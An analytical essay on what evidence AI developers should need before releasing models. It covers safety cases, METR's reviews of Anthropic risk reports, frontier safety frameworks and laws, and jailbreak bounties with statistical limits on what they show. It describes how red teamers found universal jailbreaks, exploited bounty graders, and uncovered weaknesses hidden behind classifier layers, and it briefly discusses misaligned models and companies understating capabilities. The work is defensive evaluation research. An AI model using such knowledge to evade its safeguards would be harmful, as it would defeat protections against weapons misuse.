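In 1962, Congress reversed the default for selling new drugs in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a drug maker had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Makers then had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's approval before they could sell it, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency does not act.

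All four parts of this burden are clear. The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. For effectiveness, the law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which the FDA has traditionally taken to mean at least two trials. The FDA, which earns nothing from the drug's sales, judges the evidence.

Sunstein's worry applies here too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year and had cost patients more than they saved them. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the amendments caused, but few would say the caution did no harm.

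A release decision could adopt the burden of proof used in drug approval more easily than it could adopt the tests. Patients in a trial don't try to make the drug fail, and the drug stays the same after approval, whereas attackers adapt and safeguards change. Two red-team exercises that found no failures would therefore be much weaker evidence of future performance than two successful drug trials. Drug trials can also take years, while AI companies now replace their models within months.

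### Safety cases and their critics

A developer can use a safety case to meet a burden of proof when no standard test exists. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The regulator asks each operator to argue that its particular platform is safe, then looks for flaws in the argument, instead of checking the platform against a list of required equipment.

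The writer starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. A developer might claim that releasing a certain model will not noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack. It could rest this on four smaller claims:

- Attackers need many correct answers over a long period, so a single leaked answer helps them little.
- Finding a universal jailbreak would take a skilled team several weeks.
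- The company would notice and block a working jailbreak within days.
- Thieves are very unlikely to get the model's files.

The first claim needs interviews with biologists, the second needs red-team results, the third needs drills of the response team, and the fourth needs a security audit. Some misuse safety cases also attach numbers to such claims, but even without numbers, a critic can use the structure to see which claims to challenge. If the response team took three weeks to notice a simulated jailbreak, the third claim fails, and the argument has to rest on the other claims.

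Anthropic now publishes something close to this. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. Several of the claims include hedges such as "somewhat unlikely", and a separate part of the report lists limitations.

A safety case can mislead if nobody involved wants it to fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format encourages this, because people who have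 to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence when they should look for ways it could cause an accident.

Companies can reduce the problem by paying a separate team to attack the argument and by stating in advance what would refute it. The ASL-3 standard, for example, required Anthropic to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. Neither measure helps much if the claims are too vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible than check companies' arguments. Claims about misuse are somewhat easier to test because a red team can try to break a safeguard, but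 the claim that a safeguard is "robust to persistent attempts" is also vague unless someone specifies how persistent the attempts are.

### When a reviewer accepts the conclusion but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risks from its models' own behavior and from AI that automates research. These reviews do not test safeguards against misuse, but they show what happens when outsiders judge a company's case.

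*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

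This difference matters for the next decision. If a risk is low because a model is weak, the company can no longer rely on that once it trains a stronger one, but some of the reassurance may carry over if the risk is low because the safeguards work.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report. That report claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been compatible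 with a chance of 1% or 49%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it. The company did not follow up in the same way with the people whose answers implied low risk. Everyone also read in the survey's opening line that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of those conversations. Still, the process was one-sided in the way Leveson described, which can happen without anyone intending it.

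METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion based on that report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A committee deciding before release could not have had those months of experience, so its case would have been weaker than the one METR found inadequate.

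Whether Anthropic met its burden in these cases depends on what it had to show. If the conclusion only had to be probably true, evidence from any source could support it, and METR supplied some. If the company had to establish the conclusion with its own argument, it failed. The second requirement seems better for a release decision, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion through a weak argument has no reliable way to notice when that conclusion stops being correct.

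Reviewers also depend on what a company lets them see and publish. The October review rested solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree on this, and readers cannot fully check who is right.

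### What the developers' own frameworks require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for dangerous capabilities. None of the three contains a number that safeguards must reach.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is deployed. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but leaves the internal advisory group and the executives it advises to decide what counts as sufficient.

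Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff write what it calls a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The company's stated aim is to reduce risks to "manageable levels". The framework is clearer than OpenAI's about the form the proof must take, but similarly vague about how strong it must be.

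Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The Opus 4 decision rested on a list of criteria that its safeguards had to satisfy. In February 2026 the company replaced the whole policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is organized around a roadmap of safety goals, industry-wide recommendations, and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. According to the Anthropic change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had the power since April to request these reviews and must approve the reviewers.

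The policy advocate Nathan Calvin charges that version 3 of the policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now promises to explain publicly what it believes about the risks and gives outsiders more of a role in judging that explanation, but on Calvin's reading it no longer promises to hold back if the explanation is inadequate.

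OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Such clauses make some sense because withholding something already available elsewhere prevents little harm, but they also mean that the most careless developer can lower the standard for the others.

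### What the law requires

Recent laws oblige developers to disclose far more than they oblige them to prove.

| Rule | What the developer has to show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, and a state emergency office for risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its safety framework | The public and the state |
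| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | What an annual audit covers | An independent auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, to standards due in January 2027 | Outside auditors |

California's law has applied since January 2026 to the largest developers of frontier models. Each developer's framework must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model, but the law does not define "adequate". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can therefore comply by publishing a lax framework and following it, but would break the law if it published a strict framework and ignored it.

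New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

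The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a real burden of proof. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to go ahead only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. They must send the AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion in detail, including the safety margins they allowed and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Having to list those conditions is a good remedy for one-sided argument, because the developer must write down what would prove it wrong. The developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgment, but under the AI Act the Commission can overrule it by having the model restricted or withdrawn.

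The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

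Under each of these rules, a developer that has made the required disclosures can release its model without waiting for permission, whereas a drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

### Whether a burden that nobody can meet is a ban

Nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered jailbreak. If developers had to prove it, they could not release any capable model, and critics of strict standards could fairly say that this burden of proof amounts to a ban.

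Most people want a ban on a few capabilities. Developers already refuse to give the general public detailed help with biological weapons, while releasing the rest of the model. Applying the burden of proof to each dangerous capability separately restricts much less than applying it to whole models. But the difficulty remains, because developers enforce the ban with the same refusals and classifiers whose strength is in doubt.

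A burden of proof that a company cannot meet may also lead it to understate its model's dangerous capabilities instead of improving its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that one of Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy was an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Under the old rules, reaching that threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The point is more credible because Anthropic was describing a weakness in its own policy, although the new policy also binds the company less.

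The best reply to the objection is that the standard can differ between kinds of release. In the formula above, the harm from a wrong release depends on how many people get access and how much the developer can undo. Suppose a developer judges a wrong release to be 9 times as bad as wrongly holding back if only a few hundred vetted users get the capability, 99 times as bad for a hosted release to everyone, and 999 times as bad for open weights. If 1,500 hours of testing found no jailbreak, the developer would meet the invented table's standard for the vetted users but not for either wider release. It could then release the capability to those users, and it would know roughly how much more evidence it needed for a hosted release to everyone.

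Anthropic built a similar distinction into its 2025 standard. It noted that developers who release a model's weights might find the red-teaming criterion difficult or impossible to meet, because anyone with the weights can probably remove the safeguards through further training. The criterion could therefore allow a developer to host a model but in effect prohibit releasing its weights.

The reply is weaker where a release is less reversible than it seems, for example when vetted users have already saved exploits. A sliding standard also gives a company an incentive to describe each release as small and easy to reverse. The company should therefore decide what counts as limited access, and how much evidence each level requires, before the red teams report.

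## What red teams and bounties can show

A red team that breaks a safeguard shows that it can be broken, but a red team that fails shows much less, and how much depends on how the developer ran the exercise. If five generalists fail over a weekend, the safeguards could still be weak. That is much less likely if specialists who know the system's design spend months trying for a large reward and fail.

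A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders who report a way past the safeguards. It is a form of red teaming in which the developer has less control over what the attackers do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype. One classifier read the requests and another read the model's answers. Anthropic had trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it called a constitution.

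### Designing the exercise

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. Its headline number of participants, about 183, includes only those it counted as active, meaning people who made at least 15 queries and whom the classifiers blocked at least three times.

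Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the program, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. Because real attackers don't get this help, giving it to testers makes a failure to break the system more informative but a success somewhat less alarming.

Testers can learn more if they can attack each safeguard separately, because a strong layer can otherwise hide a weak one. OpenAI has let AISI use versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and has switched off individual protections during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of a hidden weakness. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. With the full production safeguards on, every version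 refused them, so testers who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

Participants tailor their attacks to what the developer pays for. In its first bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons the jailbreak answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no reason to look for jailbreaks that gave more detailed answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000, paid a bonus for more detail, and moved money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones.

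The same evidence can support different conclusions, depending on how a developer defines a successful attack. Participants in the first bounty submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, but nine gave substantive answers to more than six. If an answer had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. A developer could truthfully announce either that nobody broke the system or that nine reports answered most of the questions. The choice of questions matters too, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. Developers should therefore pick questions that a real attacker would need answered. Companies and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic has since proposed one.

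Someone also has to grade the answers. Anthropic used a language model to compare each answer with a checklist drawn from unguarded answers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in this grading, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. An automated grader could also miss a dangerous answer in an unusual form. It would be sensible for subject experts, preferably with no stake in the launch, to check the best answers and a sample of the failures.

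Finally, the developer has to record everyone's hours, including those of people who found nothing. Anthropic used usage logs and a survey of participants to estimate a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that self-reported hours may be too high. In the later tests, it excluded users whose requests the classifiers seldom blocked, since some might have been using the free access for other purposes.

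Reports that give only the successful attacker's time can mislead. In those later tests, the participant who found the best attack on the newest system spent 30 hours on it, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The developer needs the total to estimate how often a large group would succeed, because the 30 hours indicate only what a talented attacker might need.

### What a clean result rules out

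Suppose each attempt on a system has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works when *n* counts hours, if successes arrive at a steady average rate.

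If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or 0.001 per hour. If attackers as good as the testers then spend a million hours on the system after release, the test result is compatible with up to 1,000 successes. To lower the bound to one success per million hours, the developer would need three million hours of testing without a success, or about 1,500 people working full time for a year. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour. At that rate, three million hours would cost $60 million. A substantial change to the safeguards would then put much of the result in doubt.

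The true rate could be far below the bound, so the bound should not be read as an estimate. The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability depends partly on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, as it was for the classifier scores. A person who spends 100 hours on one idea has made closer to one attempt than a hundred. In the extreme case, each person either can or can't find a universal jailbreak, however long they try. The sample in Anthropic's first bounty would then be 183 people instead of 4,720 hours, and the bound would be 3/183, or 1.6% of people like them. Among 5,000 similar attackers, up to 82 could succeed. A developer should report the number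 of active people as well as their hours.

The result is better for the developer if testers are more skilled than attackers. If one hour of a tester's work is worth ten hours of an average attacker's, a million attacker hours equal 100,000 tester hours, and the 1,000 possible successes fall to 100. But nobody has measured that ratio, and a tester's hour could be worth less than an hour of the most capable attackers' work.

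### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. The usual target for critical flight systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met that target.

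Part of their argument is a calculation of how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, a rate *λ* has a weight proportional to e^(−*λT*), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by then. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these weights gives *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of getting through a second period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

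With the same starting beliefs, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 hours will also produce none. The chance that the next million hours will produce none is 0.3%. A developer that starts with more confidence in its safeguards will get a higher number, but most of that number will come from its initial confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as a good record with similar products, careful development methods, and the use of several separately written programs. They thought these could support moderate claims but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Separately written programs, for instance, tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. They advised against designs whose safety depends on software being that reliable.

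Safeguards don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, since one jailbreak is much less harmful than a plane crash. But safeguards are harder to test, because attackers search for conditions the testers missed.

The test itself might also be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues gave a way to account for this doubt. Suppose someone is 1 − *x* confident that a system's probability of failure, each time somebody relies on it, is below *y*. In the worst case, the probability is *y* if they are right, and the system always fails if they are wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

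(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For a safeguard, a failure could mean that one serious attacker gets the help needed for a whole project.

| Doubt about the claim (*x*) | Claimed failure probability (*y*) | Upper bound on the overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

Making the claim a hundred times stronger, as in the second row, barely changes the bound, while cutting the doubt from 5% to 1% divides it by almost five.

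The doubt can have ordinary causes. One report in Anthropic's first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. A software error had kept showing users a little text after the classifier flagged it. Further attacks on a correctly built copy would not have revealed that error. A developer can reduce this kind of doubt by testing the exact system it will release.

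It can also make the worst case less bad. If account reviews would still stop 80% of serious attackers after every other safeguard had failed, a 5% doubt would add only one percentage point to the total, and the bound in the table's first row would fall from 5.1% to about 1.1%.

### What happened in the main exercises

In February 2025, just after publishing the results of its first bounty, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The prototype had blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product, and the new version was far less restrictive. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but four people eventually got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

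This outcome would not have been surprising even if the two systems had been identical. By the formula above, after 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, the chance of going another 3,700 hours without one would be only 56%.

Cunningham and colleagues then report tests of four systems, each with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the previous-generation system, two in a system whose classifier read requests and answers together, five in a two-stage version that used less compute, and one in the production system, which also monitors the model's activations.

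OpenAI has disclosed much less about its bounties. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms two months later. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

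The newest program dates from July 9, 2026, when OpenAI made its bounty permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Participants apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone won an earlier round, how many people took part or how long they spent.

| System | Effort | Top reward | Universal jailbreaks |
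|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, January 2025 paper | About 183 active people, 4,720 hours | $15,000 | None |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, 3,700 hours | $20,000 | One |
| Anthropic's last-generation system | 695,000 queries | At least $25,000 | Four |
| Anthropic's classifier for requests and answers together | 226,000 queries | At least $25,000 | One |
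| Anthropic's two-stage system | 569,000 queries | $35,000 | None in the bounty, some outside it |
| Anthropic's production system, January 2026 paper | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | $35,000 | None |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Not in the announcements | $25,000 | Not in the announcements |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Not in the announcements | $50,000 since July | Not in the announcements |

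The two-stage system is the best example of why a release committee should not rely on a bounty alone. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found some, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. A committee that had seen only the bounty results would have been wrong about whether such jailbreaks existed.

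Anthropic's production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the last-generation system. This nearly fourfold difference rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the production system were no better than the last-generation one, that many queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is probably real, because Anthropic also had technical reasons to expect it, but this comparison doesn't establish its size.

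The 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak also prove little by themselves. They give an upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 580 hours. The Claude Fable 5 bounty, which produced none in just over 1,000 hours, gives a bound of about one per 330 hours.

When Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an unreleased system, it began with participants from its earlier program. This saved time because they already knew how to attack this type of safeguard, but they may also have overlooked the same kinds of weaknesses as before.

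### What an unclaimed reward is worth

If a company offers a $50,000 reward for a break and nobody claims it, finding one may cost more than that. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter developed this idea in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002). In Schechter's market for vulnerabilities, a company raises its reward until somebody reports a flaw. An unclaimed reward suggests a minimum cost of finding a flaw, and a claimed one suggests a maximum. Testers might wait for a higher reward, but a competitor may then report the flaw first.

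OpenAI could in principle learn something about the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by doubling its reward. If nobody had found one for $25,000 and somebody then did for $50,000, the cost would probably lie between those amounts.

The inference is weaker than it looks, even if bounty hunters care only about money. Suppose they value their time at $100 an hour, so a $50,000 reward would pay for 500 hours. If they spend all 500 hours and fail, the rule of three rules out only an average search time below about 167 hours, or $16,700 of work. The unclaimed reward therefore shows only that the average search would cost at least about a third of the reward. Hunters may also stop much sooner. If they think they have a one in ten chance of winning, the reward is worth only $5,000 to them, or 50 hours of work. A developer with a reputation for strong safeguards could therefore get less testing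 for the same reward.

Rival buyers weaken the inference further. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought software exploits and resold them to governments, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without the owner doing anything. A jailbreak that got dangerous biological help would have fewer obvious buyers, but someone who wanted to use it in an attack wouldn't sell it to OpenAI for $50,000. Bounty results come from people willing to report what they find, not from the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

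OpenAI has a good reason to require nondisclosure agreements, which prevent working jailbreaks from spreading. But the agreements also deter some researchers who would otherwise take part, because those who make their living or reputation by publishing gain less from it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a reward is unclaimed or was claimed by someone who can't discuss it, although OpenAI's decision-makers can.

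Fear of punishment has a similar effect. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service and account suspensions discourage independent safety research. They asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. This fear is especially strong in biology, where a test request can look just like preparation for a crime. A formal bounty gives permission to test only to applicants the company accepts.

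Some people aren't interested in bounties, and fewer than half of those Anthropic invited to its first one became active. But the public demonstration attracted 3,700 hours of work in about a week for modest prizes, so curiosity and prestige evidently matter too. The size of a reward is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it produces, and a developer that has recorded the hours worked should use those instead.

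A claimed reward is much better evidence than an unclaimed one. Anthropic's participants took 100 hours to find the universal jailbreak in the combined request-and-answer system. At $100 an hour, that is $10,000 of work, so the developer knows at least one person could break the system for about that much.

### Acting on a break, a patch or silence

When testers get past the safeguards, the decider can conclude that the safeguards fail against someone with that much time, skill and access. Before changing the release plan, the developer should reproduce the attack on the production system, check whether the answers are correct, and find out how many other requests the attack works for.

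Partial breaks are harder to judge. The most successful participant in Anthropic's first bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues modeled a weapons project as a series of steps, with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If an attacker needed detailed answers at all ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all would be only 0.6%. That figure is not a reliable basis for a release decision, because a real attacker could try again or find a missing step in a textbook.

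A single break also gives only a very rough idea of how many more to expect. One high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 90% confidence, with average rates from one per 370 hours to one per 34,000 hours.

Once the developer has patched a weakness and someone has tested the patch, the decider can conclude that the reported attack no longer works. After SecureBio reported the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same benchmark. SecureBio received the updated release candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later, which left little time to look for related weaknesses. New testers should attack a patched system and be free to try attacks other than the one that prompted the patch. Testing done before the patch is weaker evidence, because the patch may have introduced a new weakness.

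Comparing separate teams' findings can help the developer estimate how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose one team finds six jailbreaks and another finds five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so it may have found about half of all that exist. Its five would then imply a total of about ten, of which the two teams know eight. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If the teams' findings don't overlap at all, the developer should assume that many more remain.

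If nobody reports a break, the committee deciding on release needs to know how hard people tried to find one. After 3,000 recorded hours without a break on the system the company will actually release, the committee has good evidence that people like the testers would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, but not that none exists. If the company can't say how many people took part or how long they spent, the committee should give the lack of reports almost no weight.

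## Turning attack effort into an estimate of risk

Suppose skilled testers need 40 hours to defeat a model's safeguards. That would put off a merely curious person, but not someone who plans to spend a year on an attack. To judge whether 40 hours is enough, a release committee also needs to know how many people will attempt serious harm, how long they will persist, and how much the model would help them.

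*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could combine these quantities. The paper, by a team that included researchers from AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, presents a safety case for an imaginary hosted assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year. To support this, the developer measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack, then calculates how much harm that delay prevents. The case covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts a project as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

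### Measuring evasion cost

Evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of forbidden requests answered. To measure it, experts on the threat first write a set of requests that covers each stage of a harmful project, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune them to the test. Real weapons questions could be dangerous to show even to testers, so the developer may substitute safer ones if it can demonstrate that its safeguards block them just as firmly.

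Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, and can reword them, split them up and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards). Each red teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent on evasion. The curve rises steadily if the red teamer needs a new trick for every request. If they find a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, it stays at zero until then and soon afterwards rises almost to the maximum.

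Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of account bans separately. If the developer really banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the developer would learn less about the other safeguards. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't try. Suppose a tester gets 20 answers in 10 hours but would have lost three accounts. If each replacement takes eight hours to get, the adjusted time is 34 hours.

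The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could complete all the requests before the next update. So during the test, the developer also patches them after every three fulfilled requests, because its experts think a novice can't use more than three answers a day.

Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. This step is weak because an attack may take months, while pre-release tests rarely last that long. Partly for this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers keep attacking the system after release.

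### The uplift model

The next step converts evasion cost into harm. It uses four equations:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | Uplift, the expected harm per year that the safeguarded model adds |
| R(none), R(post) | Expected harm per year without the model, and with the safeguarded model |
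| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
| t | Time an attacker invests in an attempt |
| f(t) | Probability density of t, which describes how many attackers invest how much time |
| p_none(t), p_pre(t), p_post(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the model, with the unsafeguarded model, and with the safeguarded model |
| r | Number of requests the attacker has had answered |
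| Q | Number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded model |
| E(r) | Total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered |

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm.

The last equation uses the red team's results. Without safeguards, an attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) to that time, after which the attacker has the same chance of success as before. In this risk model, safeguards prevent harm only by slowing attackers down, so that some run out of time or patience.

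The paper's equation for R(none) has p_pre where its definitions require p_none. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines R(none) as the risk when no assistant is deployed. As printed, the equation would make the uplift of any model with working safeguards negative.

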